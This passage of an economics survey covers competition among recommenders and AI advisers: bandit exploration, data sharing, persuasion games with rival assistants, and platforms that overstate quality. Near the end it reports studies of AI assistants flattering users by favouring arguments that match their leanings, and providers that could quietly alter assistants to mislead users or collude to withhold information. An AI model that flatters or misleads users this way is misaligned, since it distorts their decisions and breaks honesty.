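One reply to all these models is that people use platforms every day and learn from their mistakes. Inderst and Ottaviani made a similar argument, that reputation already limits bad financial advice. Gabaix and Laibson mention a version by Ayres and Nalebuff, who think firms charge high prices for extras partly by mistake, since low prices would earn them a good reputation and more profit.

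Learning does make hidden charges harder to sustain. Suppose each customer of a bank faces the same fee several times. In Gabaix and Laibson's extended model, the share of unwary customers must then exceed

(e/p̄) × (times a customer faces the fee) / (times an unwary customer pays it before learning).

When customers face a $20 fee five times and avoiding it costs $10 each time, the condition requires 50 per cent of them to start out unwary. That share rises to 62.5 per cent if unwary customers learn to avoid the fee after paying it four times. If they learn after two payments, it rises to 125 per cent, so the condition fails even if every customer starts out unwary.

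Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence from Agarwal and colleagues that customers pay less in such bank fees the longer they have held an account. They also say hidden charges might last because new customers keep arriving, people forget small costs, and firms invent new charges. Magazines that test products can speed up learning, but they may lack money or have incentives to give bad advice.

Reputation disciplines firms best when customers can see what went wrong, know which firm was responsible, and still have many similar choices to make. A bank fee is listed on a statement with its amount, but a poor ranking leaves no such record, and the platform may have changed it by the time a user judges it.

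Experience also can't solve every problem in these models. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, the user correctly judges how addictive each platform is, and competition can still leave her worse off. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user already knows what an average visit is worth, but at a p of 90 per cent she keeps coming back for a net value of 1 when the same platform could give her 10.

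## Models of recommenders that learn from their own users

Most of the models so far assume that a platform could serve its users well if it chose to. But a new recommender first has to learn what to recommend from the people who use it. The quality of the service each user gets therefore depends on how many others have joined, and a rival with a better algorithm may have no users to learn from.

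### The cost of trying something new

Computer scientists call it exploration when a bandit algorithm tries an option whose value is uncertain. Exploration tends to leave the person who receives that option worse off, but it helps everyone the algorithm serves afterwards.

The music service in the earlier example, which plays ten songs, might have many listeners with the same taste. Familiar songs are still worth 5 each, but the new style is now less promising. There is a one in four chance that its songs are worth 9 each, and otherwise they are worth 1 each. The first trial is therefore worth 3 on average, and it reveals whether the style is good. A lone listener who hears only familiar songs gets 50. If her first song is a trial, she can expect 3 from it and 6 from each of the other nine, because she then hears the new style if it is good and familiar songs if it isn't. Her expected total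 is 57.

With 100 listeners, one trial is enough for all of them. Suppose the service can experiment only with first songs, and that each listener has a chance x of getting the new style. If n people use the service, each can expect

50 − 2x + 9 × [1 − (1 − x)ⁿ].

The second term is her average loss from trying the new style herself, and the third is the gain if at least one listener tries it. For 100 listeners the best x is about 6 per cent, which gives each of them 58.86.

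### Why nobody moves to a better algorithm

The single-user theorem of Jagadeesan and colleagues is a special case of a model with N users. As before, two platforms commit to algorithms, and each user then picks one platform and stays there. In every round, each platform makes recommendations and learns from its users' reactions.

Each item has the same value for every user, so one user's reaction to an item is evidence of its value to all users. R_A(n) is the value a user can expect from algorithm A when n people, including her, use it. The "user quality level" is the lowest value that any user gets in any equilibrium among the users, given the algorithms the platforms have chosen.

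Suppose first that each platform keeps its data to itself. An incumbent has all 100 users, and its algorithm gives each of them 0.80. A rival adopts the best available algorithm, which would give each user 0.95 if they all moved. A user who moved alone would get only 0.70, because the rival would have only her data to learn from, and no algorithm could give her more with that data. Since no user gains by moving alone, they all stay with the incumbent.

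In general, users stay on platform 1 when R_A₁(N) is at least R_A₂(1). They wait for one another to leave, as on the social network in the earlier example, but here a user who leaves loses the benefit of other people's data rather than their company. Taking her own listening record with her would help her little.

Users don't split between the platforms either, if every extra user improves the service. Suppose they did split and nobody wanted to move. If a user on platform 1 moved to platform 2, she would make its service slightly better than it is now. Since she still doesn't want to move, she must already be better off than platform 2's users. By the same reasoning, they must be better off than she is, which is impossible.

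The incumbent in the example could lower its quality from 0.80 to 0.70 and still keep every user. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the quality levels possible in equilibrium are exactly those from 0.70 to 0.95. For any level in that range, there is an equilibrium in which both platforms use an algorithm that gives that quality to 100 users, and all 100 join the same platform. Neither platform can be certain of gaining anyone by changing its algorithm, since no algorithm offers a lone switcher more than 0.70. If both platforms offered less than 0.70 even with all 100 users, one of them could adopt the best algorithm for a lone user and be sure of attracting someone.

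Competition therefore guarantees each user only the quality they would get if there were no other users. Whether they get more depends on which equilibrium the market reaches. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue informally that the order of entry can produce the worst equilibrium. If one platform opens slightly earlier, everyone joins it, and a later rival can win them over only if it offers a lone user more than the incumbent offers with all 100 users. Concern for reputation could raise quality within the range of equilibria, while revenue from recommending certain content could lower it.

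The range is wide when users care about the long run, but narrows to a single value if they care only about the next recommendation, which the platform makes before it has learned anything from them.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, a 2026 paper on companies that sell AI models, studies a similar feedback loop over time, in which use generates data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more use. The paper derives a threshold for the strength of this loop. Several firms can coexist stably below the threshold, but one firm takes the market above it.

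### Sharing data between rivals

If rival platforms had to pool their data, a user who switched platforms alone would lose nothing by switching. In a 2019 report on digital competition policy, Crémer, de Montjoye and Schweitzer proposed shared access to data as a remedy for dominance. Jagadeesan and colleagues find that sharing data removes one obstacle but creates another.

In the music service example, if two platforms share their data and both give each listener a 6 per cent chance of a trial, one of them could stop experimenting. A listener who joined it would free-ride on the other platform's users, avoiding trials herself while still benefiting from theirs, so she could expect 58.98 instead of 58.86. Every listener has the same reason to move, and if they all did, nobody would try the new style.

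The only equilibrium in which both platforms use the same algorithm has a trial rate of about 1.5 per cent. A listener still loses 2 on average by making a trial, but the risk that nobody else will make one is now high enough that she is indifferent between making one and not.

| Arrangement | Chance of a trial for each listener | Chance that nobody tries | Value to each listener |
|---|---|---|---|
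| One listener alone | 100% | 0% | 57.00 |
| 100 listeners, separate data, best equilibrium | 6.0% | 0.2% | 58.86 |
| 100 listeners, shared data | 1.5% | 22% | 57.00 |

When platforms keep their data separate, the best outcome can last, because a listener who leaves to avoid trials also loses the benefit of their results. When platforms share data, each one has to give every listener what suits her individually, given what the other listeners are doing, and this differs from what would suit all listeners together.

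Listeners in this example gain nothing from one another under data sharing, partly because the example allows only one round of trials. Jagadeesan and colleagues construct cases in which trials can continue, with one option of known value and another that is either good or bad. When users weigh all rounds equally, the outcome with shared data falls strictly between the optimum for a lone user and the optimum for all users. It also falls between the worst and best equilibria with separate data.

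They conclude that steering a market with separate data towards its best equilibrium would serve users better than making platforms share data, but they don't describe how to do this. To steer the market, a regulator would need some idea of how good the service could be, whereas it could order data sharing without knowing that.

Rivals may not want to share data voluntarily. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026) argues that close competitors have less to gain from exchanging data than firms in separate markets with complementary needs. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) proposes a family of contracts that could change this by making all firms gain equally, so that none falls behind by helping a competitor. Users may not gain even when the firms do. In *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026),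 which takes robotics as its main case, pooling data raises welfare in "deep, elastic industries" but is self-defeating in those short of capacity.

### What the many-user theorems assume

Users in this model know both algorithms, share the same tastes and can't switch platforms midway. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue informally that if the platforms share data, letting users switch in every round would leave the equilibria unchanged. They leave the question open for platforms with separate data, because the answer would depend on what each user had learned from her own experience.

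The guaranteed minimum also requires all users to choose the same service. Suppose both music services keep separate data and use the 1.5 per cent trial rate, and each listener chooses between them by tossing a coin. This is also an equilibrium, because the services are equally good. But each service learns from only about half the listeners, so the value to each listener falls to about 54.8, less than she would get as the only user of the best algorithm.

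### Users who come only once

A platform that experiments may lose the user it meant to learn from. Mansour, Slivkins and Wu proved in 2018 that this risk can stop platforms from experimenting at all. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) presents their theorems together with simulations. In the model, users arrive one at a time, choose one of two firms, receive one recommendation and leave. They know the firms' algorithms and their own place in the queue, but not what happened to earlier users.

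Suppose 100 listeners each want one song, with the same values as before. A "greedy" algorithm always plays whatever looks best at the moment, so it plays familiar songs and the listeners get 500 in total. An algorithm that tries the new style on the first listener gives her 3 on average and each of the others 6, for a total of 597.

If the two algorithms compete, the first listener chooses the greedy firm, where she gets 5 instead of 3. The other firm has learned nothing and still has to run its trial, so the second listener and everyone after her avoid it too. The general theorem is that when every user picks the firm with the higher expected reward, a firm that departs from the greedy algorithm loses all users from that point on. The only equilibrium is for both firms to be greedy.

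Jagadeesan and colleagues reply that this outcome serves the users in the model, because each comes once and the greedy choice is best for her. Their theorem gives the same result for users who care only about the next recommendation. Both descriptions are right about the example. No listener would volunteer for the trial, but the 100 listeners together lose 97 because nobody does.

A few careless users can restore experimentation. If one listener in ten picks a firm at random, each arrival has at least a 5 per cent chance of going to the experimenting firm. By the twenty-third listener, the trial has probably happened, and the firm's expected value has risen above 5. Every attentive listener chooses it from then on, while those who picked it at random early on are worse off. More generally, a sufficiently better algorithm wins all the attentive users after an initial phase. But a firm can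 beat any algorithm by mixing it with the greedy one, so an equilibrium usually requires firms to randomise.

Aridor and colleagues compare this with the old economic idea that innovation is greatest under moderate competition. Their simulations, in which users judge firms by recent ratings, mostly match the theory, although the greedy algorithm isn't always the best choice under fierce competition. A firm that enters first is free to experiment and tends to choose a better algorithm, while a later entrant often chooses the greedy one. Users do better when the firms enter at different times than when they enter together.

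The head start that lets a firm experiment also keeps rivals out. Aridor and colleagues gave the first firm only its early data or only its early reputation, and either alone was a significant advantage. Data mattered more when the incumbent used an advanced algorithm, and even a small lead in data grew into a large difference in market share. They therefore doubt a common argument that extra data soon stop being useful, because it relies on how an algorithm learns without competitors. Hagiu and Wright (2020) also study firms that improve with their customers' data, but Aridor and colleagues place that study among models that focus on prices and take the rate of learning as given.

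### One user who can switch at any moment

*How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) models one user who returns indefinitely to two services and can switch between them at any moment without penalty. It drops the assumptions that a user visits only once and that her choice of service is fixed. Each service learns only about her, without using other people's data.

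A service can show her mass-market content, which she likes with probability c, or content from one of two niches. She likes items from her preferred niche with probability α and items from the other with probability 1 − α. Only niche items reveal which she prefers. A greedy service would show them only while its confidence that it has picked the right niche exceeds m = (α + c − 1)/(2α − 1), the level at which a niche item and a mass-market one are equally likely to please her. A service that plans ahead keeps showing them until its confidence falls to

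m(γ − 1)/(γ + 1 − 2m),

which is lower than m. Here γ = √(1 + 8rk), where r is the rate at which future benefits lose value, and k = α(1 − α)/(2α − 1)² is larger when her reactions are harder to interpret. A monopolist uses its own r. Two competing services both use the user's, because she would leave for the rival whenever she disliked the balance between trying and playing safe.

When α is 0.8 and c is 0.7, a monopolist with an r of 1 keeps showing niche items until confidence falls to 64 per cent. Competing services stop at 78 per cent if the user is ten times as impatient, and at m, which is 83 per cent, if the user cares only about the present.

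Cao and colleagues prove that when a single user can switch freely between competing services, their recommendations maximise her utility, given her own impatience, even when the services need time to learn. If she is impatient, she gets more popular content and less discovery than a patient monopolist would give her, which she might not endorse on reflection.

Users also gain when competing services replace a greedy algorithm with one that plans ahead, but the services may end up worse off. In one set of simulations, before the cost of upgrading, each service earns 2.99 if neither upgrades and 3.57 if both do. If only one upgrades, it earns 5.87 and its rival earns 0.97. If the upgrade costs 2, each service does better by upgrading whatever its rival does, so both upgrade and each is left with 1.57, less than if neither had. When users are impatient enough, a monopolist has more reason than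 competing firms to pay for the upgrade, even though a monopolist's upgrade makes those users worse off.

However, trying several services takes time, and some may exaggerate their quality. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models a user whose software compares offers from many platforms and learns which ones overstate their quality. The software can check only the items she consumes, so each added platform needs its own trials. Suppose her original platform is worth 0.5 per visit, one of 31 others is worth 1, the remaining 30 are worth nothing, and all claim to be worth 1. Over her first 16 choices she averages less than 0.1, compared with 0.5 if she had stayed on her original platform. By the end of a simulation with 16 platforms, users were on average better off than on their original platforms, but about a third were worse off.

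### Learning only from one's own regulars

Learning from its own users can also make a service worse for everyone else. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) studies services that update their predictions whenever somebody uses them. Each user goes to a habitual favourite with probability τ and otherwise to whichever service predicts best for her. When τ is at least one-half, in some markets each service ends up fitting only its regulars, and at least one service's error across the whole population can be arbitrarily large, even though a single model could have predicted well for everyone.

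Narang and colleagues measure accuracy over the whole population, including people who never use the service. A service that has learned to recommend only jazz may score poorly on this measure and still satisfy a jazz fan. But if its rival recommends jazz badly, she has no good alternative when the service adds more adverts, so specialisation weakens users' threat to leave.

One remedy is for a service to query its rivals' models, for instance by opening accounts with them and recording what they recommend. This bounds the service's error across the whole population if it copies a good market leader, or if most of the rivals it queries are good. In tests on film ratings, census records and product reviews, querying rivals closed much of the gap for services that had fallen behind.

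### Better predictions and worse choices

Specialisation can help users who find the right specialist. Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, assume that each user chooses at random among the firms that predict correctly for her. With two firms, a firm's market share is therefore the share of users that only it gets right, plus half the share that both get right.

Suppose two firms can each choose between a predictor that is right for 80 users in 100 and one that is right for 74, and that both predictors are right for 60 of the same users. If both firms choose the more accurate predictor, they serve 40 users each and leave 20 unserved. If one firm switches to the less accurate predictor, it serves 44 users: half of the 60 that both firms predict correctly, plus the 14 that only it does. Its rival then serves 50, and only 6 users are left unserved. In Einav and Rosenfeld's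 experiments, a few firms were enough to maximize welfare, measured as the share of users served, usually after one round of updates.

The same incentive can make better predictions harmful. In *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (2023), Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues give an example with three firms, restated here in terms of films. Of 100 viewers, 60 want a comedy and 40 a drama, and at first the services can't tell which viewers want which. Two services recommend comedies and get 30 viewers each, while the third recommends dramas and gets 40, so every viewer can find what she wants.

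With better data, the services can then divide the viewers into two groups of 50. In one, 30 want dramas and 20 want comedies, and the services again cover both. In the other, 40 want comedies and 10 want dramas. All three services recommend comedies to this second group, because each then gets a third of it, or almost 17 viewers, whereas a service that switched to dramas would get only 10. The best error rate that a single service could achieve has fallen from 40 to 30 per cent, but the share of viewers to whom no service recommends what they want has risen from zero to 10 per cent.

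With m equally well-known firms and two possible answers, a minority in a group gets a correct prediction only if its share of the group exceeds 1/m. Better data create more groups in which the minority is too small for any firm to serve. The 2023 paper also reports the effect in simulations with a standard collection of labelled photographs, where firms that started from better image-recognition networks sometimes served users less accurately overall. The effect disappears with only two equally well-known firms, because their users' error rate always equals that of the best single predictor. Better data then help users, but having a second firm does not.

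## Models and simulations of rival AI advisers

A recommender influences people through what it shows them. An AI assistant also answers questions and gives reasons, so its provider can influence users through what the assistant tells them and leaves out. Economists had already studied whether competition makes human advisers, such as opposing lawyers, reveal what they know.

### Two lawyers and a judge

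In a standard economic model called Bayesian persuasion, an informed adviser commits to a rule for what to report in each situation. The listener knows the rule, hears the report and chooses what is best for her given both. The adviser can withhold or blur information, but can't mislead her about how often it does so.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives a courtroom example, restated here with 90 defendants, 60 of them guilty. The judge gets 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 when the judge convicts a guilty person and 1 when she convicts an innocent one. The defence lawyer gets 2 when the judge acquits an innocent person and 1 when she acquits a guilty one. Both lawyers know who is guilty.

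If the judge hears only the prosecutor, the prosecutor does best to reveal nothing. Sixty of the 90 defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts everyone and gets 30 verdicts wrong. If she hears only the defence lawyer, he reports that 60 defendants are innocent, though 30 of them are guilty. The judge knows that half of them are guilty. If she acquits when the odds are even, she acquits all 60 and again gets 30 verdicts wrong. Hearing both lawyers doesn't help if each behaves as though the other were absent, because the prosecutor still reveals nothing.

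The outcome changes once the lawyers respond to each other. With full disclosure, the prosecutor gets 120 and the defence lawyer 60, a total of 180. The lawyers' payoffs always add up to the judge's, so any wrong verdict brings their total below 180. At least one lawyer then gets less than he would with full disclosure, and he can gain by revealing everything because his opponent can't take the information back. So the judge gets all 90 verdicts right in every equilibrium.

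Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica studied the general case and showed that adding advisers can't reduce the information revealed if the listener hears every report, according to Gradwohl and colleagues in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020). How much more they reveal depends on what the advisers want. Ravindran and Cui, in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020), prove that advisers with exactly opposed interests reveal everything in every equilibrium, under a technical condition. Collina and colleagues point out that this condition fails whenever there are more possible situations than actions, as there usually are. Ravindran and Cui also cite other models in which competition reduces disclosure.

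Gradwohl and colleagues find that two rivals are enough to give full information to a listener who has time for only one adviser. They assume that the advisers are unsure of each other's aims and that any of them might share the listener's. Au and Kawai's *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models advisers who each disclose the quality of their own proposal. Each adviser reveals more as rivals are added, but disclosure is full only in the limit of infinitely many advisers. In a laboratory experiment, *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), a second adviser increased both the information revealed and the listener's earnings, but the advisers revealed less than theory predicts and stopped short of full disclosure.

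### The market alignment condition

The courtroom argument worked because the two lawyers' interests added up to the judge's. Collina and colleagues turn this into a general condition on a market of AI assistants. Let u(a, y) be the user's utility when she takes action a in situation y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the utility of provider i, the company behind assistant i. The market alignment condition requires weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

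|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every situation. The alignment error ε measures how far the weighted sum is from the user's interests. No single provider has to share those interests.

Their main example is a doctor who consults assistants made by drug companies. Suppose the right drug is worth 10 to a patient and the wrong one 6. Each of two makers values the patient's benefit, but also gains 6 when the doctor prescribes its own drug. For a patient who needs drug A, the payoffs are:

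| Prescription | Patient's benefit | Maker A | Maker B | Makers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 10 | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| Drug B | 6 | 6 | 12 | 9 |

Maker B would rather the doctor chose the wrong drug. But exactly one maker gains the 6, so the makers' average payoff is always the patient's benefit plus 3. The condition therefore holds with equal weights, c = −3 and no error. This requires the makers of all the relevant drugs to offer assistants.

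The condition can also hold if every provider tries to serve the user but makes independent random errors, since these tend to cancel. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many assistants are enough. With ten actions, ten situations and utilities between 0 and 1, it takes 415 assistants for a 95 per cent chance that the plain average of their utilities is within 0.1 of the user's for every action in every situation. Fewer may be enough, since this is a worst-case bound. But companies that train on similar data may make similar errors, which don't cancel however many companies there are.

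### Three guarantees

The game has four steps:

1. Each provider commits to an assistant, meaning a fixed rule for how it will respond in any conversation.
2. The user learns how the assistants behave and decides how to use them.
3. A situation arises, about which the user and the assistants each have some information.
4. They talk, the user acts, and she and all the providers receive their payoffs.

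Collina and colleagues compare what the user gets in equilibrium with what she would get from a single assistant whose provider fully shared her goals. They prove three results, all of which assume market alignment.

| How the user behaves | Further assumption | Her guaranteed utility |
|---|---|---|
| Consults all the assistants and acts on what she learns as well as possible | A fully aligned assistant could teach her exactly which action is best | At most 2ε below the aligned assistant's |
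| Consults all of them, states her beliefs honestly, and usually but not always picks the best action | What she knows becomes less useful once she has the assistants' information | At most 2ε below the best possible, less allowances for errors in her estimates and choices |
| Tries them all, then uses only the best one | None | At most 2ε below the aligned assistant's |

The allowance for errors in the second result can be very large. For a choice between two actions, the formulas require about 120 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee, with 95 per cent probability, that the user's estimates are within 0.1 of the truth. Real conversations might converge much faster, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

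The third result has the simplest proof. Suppose half the doctor's patients need drug A and half need drug B, and the best assistant on offer always recommends A. Her patients then benefit by 8 on average. Maker A gets 14 and maker B gets 8, an average of 11. If either maker offered an honest assistant, the doctor would switch to it, her patients would benefit by 10, and each maker would get 13. Maker B would gain 5 by offering one, so the original situation is not an equilibrium.

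The same reasoning applies whenever patients get less than 10, because the makers' average is then below 13. The doctor would choose an honest assistant from any maker, which would raise the average to 13, so at least one maker must gain by offering one. If the weighted sum only approximates the user's interests, its error can be as large as ε for the original outcome and ε for the honest one, so the guarantee falls by 2ε.

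Maker B gains here because it cares what the doctor prescribes even when she uses maker A's assistant. In the undercutting models, by contrast, a firm improves its service to win customers and earns nothing from those it loses. A provider that earns money from subscriptions or from the time users spend on its service has different interests from a drug maker, and the theorem does not show that such interests, combined, match the user's.

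### Tests with language models

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of imperfect assistants can match a person's judgements better than the best single assistant. For moral judgements, they used 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS collection. The "user" was a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, told to judge like an ordinary person with common sense. They had another model rephrase that instruction in 100 ways and used the 100 versions as assistants. For films, the average human rating of each film in MovieLens, a collection of viewers' ratings, stood in for the user's judgement. The assistants were 100 versions of an instruction to rate films like a typical viewer.

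With all 100 assistants available, the best non-negative combination had a squared error about 52 per cent lower than the best single assistant on ETHICS, and about 75 per cent lower on MovieLens. The best combinations used about 18 assistants for moral judgements and 26 for films. Plain averaging did poorly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single assistant. The results were similar when the assistants had more distinct characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

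A third test used OpinionQA, which contains Americans' answers to opinion surveys and nine language models' answers to the same questions. For 50 randomly chosen people on each of four groups of topics, the best weighted combination of models, with no negative weights, again fitted a person's answers better than any single model. The fit generally improved as the researchers added models.

These tests support the idea that a good combination often exists, but they don't show that a real market meets the market alignment condition. They measure average error, whereas the condition limits the error for every action and situation. They also assume that a model's answers reflect its provider's interests, but a company can sell an assistant with sensible opinions about films and still profit when the user watches the film with the lowest licence fee.

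The researchers also simulated a simple version of the competition, with one message and up to six providers. Each provider in turn could replace its rule with one that suited it better and also attracted the user. In one set-up, the providers represented fans of different kinds of film. Romance fans, for instance, rated *American Beauty* above *Forrest Gump* (0.90 to 0.88), while viewers in general preferred *Forrest Gump* (0.83 to 0.81).

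The user's utility never fell below the theoretical minimum, though it sometimes equalled it. Utility was usually higher when the alignment error was lower, and adding a second provider usually improved it significantly. According to the conference abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition does not always help when the condition fails. The simulated providers could calculate their best responses exactly. The researchers acknowledge that equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games, so real companies may never reach one.

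### Many users and one public assistant

The first paper assumes a single user, or many who all want the same thing. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) let users want different things, and find that the result depends on whether providers can treat users differently.

Suppose Ann and Ben are each deciding which of 20 shares to buy. One share is worth 1 to whoever buys it, and the others are worth nothing. Staying out is worth 0.1, which is more than the expected 0.05 from a blind guess. Two providers know which share is the right one. Provider 1 gains 1 if Ann buys it and 2 if Ben stays out, while provider 2 gains 1 if Ben buys it and 2 if Ann stays out.

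If each provider must offer the same assistant to everyone, then in one equilibrium neither assistant reveals anything. Ann and Ben both stay out, and each provider gets 2. A provider that revealed the right share would inform both of them and get only 1. Full disclosure by both providers is also an equilibrium, since neither can undo what the other reveals, but the market may not reach it.

If the providers can personalise their assistants, provider 1 gains by telling only Ann, whatever provider 2 does. Provider 2 likewise gains by telling only Ben. So both users learn the right share, and each provider gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get if both kept quiet.

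This example meets what the paper calls weak market alignment. Each provider's utility is a sum of parts, one per user, and each user's utility is a non-negative combination of the parts that concern her. With personalised assistants, a provider can improve one user's assistant without affecting anyone else, so the single-user proof applies to each user separately. Every user then gets nearly what she would get from a fully aligned provider that had only the information all the providers share. The result holds even if providers that don't meet the condition enter the market.

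In the models of users leaving a service, personalisation hurt settled viewers, because a service that could identify them could show them more adverts. No user is settled here, because each one compares all the assistants on offer to her and can freely choose any of them.

A stronger condition protects users of a public assistant. It requires each provider's own utility to be approximately a non-negative combination of the users' utilities, with at least one provider giving some weight to each user. If a provider can also reveal everything it knows, honest disclosure serves its own interests. Where full disclosure isn't possible, an assistant can ask who the user is in its first message and then tailor its answers, which adds one round of conversation.

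The stronger condition excludes many of the cases that made the original result interesting. Provider 1 fails it because it wants Ben to stay out, and the drug makers fail it because they gain from prescriptions that don't help the patient. The condition can also stop holding when another user arrives. In an example from Collina and colleagues, a provider tells its only user everything. When a second user arrives whom the provider wants to keep uninformed, it reveals nothing to either, and the first user's utility falls from 1 to two-thirds. With personalised assistants, a new user can't take away the existing users' guarantees.

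In tests on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers, the error was 30 to 40 per cent larger under the stronger condition than under the weaker one. The guarantee for a public assistant also multiplies the error by a factor that grows when no provider gives a group much weight. For the worst-served group, this factor was about 7 with the best single model and over 10,000 with the worst. With a factor of 7, an error of 0.05 allows a loss of up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one or two more models greatly reduced the factor.

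### Platforms that overstate what they offer

Users in both papers know how well each assistant would serve them. Zheng and colleagues, whose model of software that compares platforms appeared in the previous section, let platforms exaggerate. If an item's true relevance to the user is r, between 0 and 1, the platform reports

A = r + λ(1 − r),

where λ is its level of exaggeration. At λ = 0.5, an item worth 0.6 looks as if it were worth 0.8. At λ = 1, every item looks perfect.

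If the user's software takes these reports at face value, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims the maximum, because claiming less would only make a platform less likely to be chosen. All items then look the same, so the software chooses at random and the user gets the average item.

The software can defend her by keeping a record of how far each platform's past items fell short of its claims, and subtracting that amount from the next claim. This works even if every platform always claims 1, because the records come to reflect what each one really delivers. The user's gain over staying on her original platform is then at least

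G − nΨ/T − δ/(2ν).

Here G is what she would gain if all reports were accurate, n is the number of platforms, and T is the number of choices she makes. Ψ is what she loses in learning about one platform, δ is the most a platform's overstatement varies for a given user, and ν measures how random her choices are.

A platform that always exaggerates by the same amount does little lasting harm, because the software learns to correct for it. The guarantee weakens when the exaggeration varies. Zheng and colleagues mostly used settings where Ψ is about 13.4 and ν is 0.1. With those settings, 16 platforms, steady exaggeration and a G of 0.3, the user needs about 715 choices, or nearly two years at one choice a day, before the formula guarantees that she is no worse off. If the exaggeration can vary by 0.06, the formula's last term alone cancels the gain.

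The user can lose a lot in her early choices, as in the earlier example with 32 platforms. She loses less with ten platforms, but her first five choices can still go badly. She averages at most 0.3 over them if the original platform is worth 0.5, one other is worth 1, the rest are worth nothing and all claim the maximum.

Zheng and colleagues also ran simulations with 128 users, each making 4,096 choices. One market was synthetic, and the other used 2,048 musical instruments and accessories from Amazon, which the researchers grouped into virtual platforms by the similarity of their descriptions. The table shows average utility with 16 platforms, relative to staying on the original platform.

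| Platforms' behaviour | Synthetic, no records | Synthetic, with records | Amazon, no records | Amazon, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its own level of exaggeration | −0.007 | 0.055 | −0.013 | −0.008 |
| All claim the maximum | −0.062 | 0.030 | −0.016 | −0.009 |
| Each learns what pays | −0.039 | 0.048 | −0.014 | −0.008 |

Keeping records helped in every case, but in the Amazon market the average user still did slightly worse than on her original platform. When platforms learned what worked, the margin of error for that loss just included zero, and about two-thirds of users were worse off. Users lost more by choosing partly at random than they could gain from having more platforms, because the best item across all 16 was only 0.039 better than the original platform's, compared with 0.178 in the synthetic market. Exaggeration wasn't the main reason for the loss, since users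 would have lost on average even with accurate reports.

The Amazon result also depends on how the researchers measured value. They first used the similarity between a product's description and what the user was looking for. When they used predicted ratings, the average user gained about 0.009 with platforms that learned what was profitable. Neither measure is clearly right. In one sample of real ratings, people rated the products that the similarity measure favoured slightly lower, and the rating predictions were no more accurate than a simpler model that ignored the match between user and product.

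### Providers that share a bias

Market alignment relies on biases that cancel out. Suppose that instead of drug makers, both assistants belong to companies that gain 6 whenever the doctor prescribes any drug. One patient in five would do best with exercise, which is worth 10 to that patient, while either drug is worth 6. For that patient, the companies get 12 from a prescription (the patient's 6 plus their own 6) and 10 from exercise, so neither gains by offering an assistant that ever recommends exercise. If exercise is worth only 6 to everyone else, the doctor still does best to follow the assistants' advice. Her patients lose 0.8 on average, and adding more providers with the same interest would not reduce that loss.

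Flattery may be a bias of this kind. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), 1,500 people made decisions, some after talking to an AI assistant. The assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's initial leaning. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other language models from eight companies and found about as much flattery on average. A user who consulted several of these models would probably encounter the same bias repeatedly.

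The assistant's advice still made people more accurate on tasks with a right answer, and brought those who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, contrary to what most of the 249 researchers in a separate survey predicted. People also found a more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable, so providers have little reason to flatter more than they do. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already flatter about as much as users like. If so, a provider wouldn't gain users by flattering less either, and competition would leave the shared bias in place.

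### Commitment, evaluation and collusion

The theorems assume that a provider can't change its assistant after users have chosen it. Collina and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because training a model is slow and expensive, but they expect it to become less realistic as assistants change more over time. In the drug example, a maker whose honest assistant has won the doctor's contract gets 13 per patient. It could get 14 by changing the assistant to always recommend its own drug, if the doctor didn't notice. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) analyses two advisers who can misreport at a cost. In its equilibrium, the listener sometimes makes the wrong choice despite hearing both.

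Users must also be able to tell which assistant is best. By the usual statistical standards, a doctor would need to try two assistants on about 1,100 cases each, and learn the right answer to every case, to distinguish one that is right 80 per cent of the time from one that is right 75 per cent. A bias in tone is easier to notice. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), many ChatGPT users described its flattery as a deliberate business decision, and some had stopped chatting with it and used it only for practical tasks.

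Finally, the proofs consider only one provider changing its assistant at a time, so they don't rule out collusion. Whether collusion would hurt users depends on the providers' interests. The two original drug makers have nothing to gain from agreeing to mislead the doctor, because their combined payoff is highest when she prescribes the right drug. But the two providers advising Ann and Ben would each get 2 instead of 1 if they agreed to tell them nothing. Like the rivals in the advert example, they might learn to do this through repeated competition.

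## Rival matching services: models and market data

Services that match people differ from video services in two ways that affect competition. A dater who meets the right person may cancel her subscription, while a viewer who enjoys a film comes back for another. And when rival dating services divide the daters between them, each dater has fewer people to meet, whereas rival video services can all show the same film.

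Dividing a market between matching services reduces users' chances of finding a match more when the market is small. Suppose one person in 100 would suit a dater, and her town has 200 candidates. If they all use one service, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of them suits her. If they are split evenly between two services and she joins only one, the chance falls to 63 per cent. In a city with 2,000 candidates, the chance is above 99.9 per cent either way. Economists call a market thick if people in it have many potential partners, and fragmented if those partners are divided between separate services.

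### Why a matchmaker might delay a match

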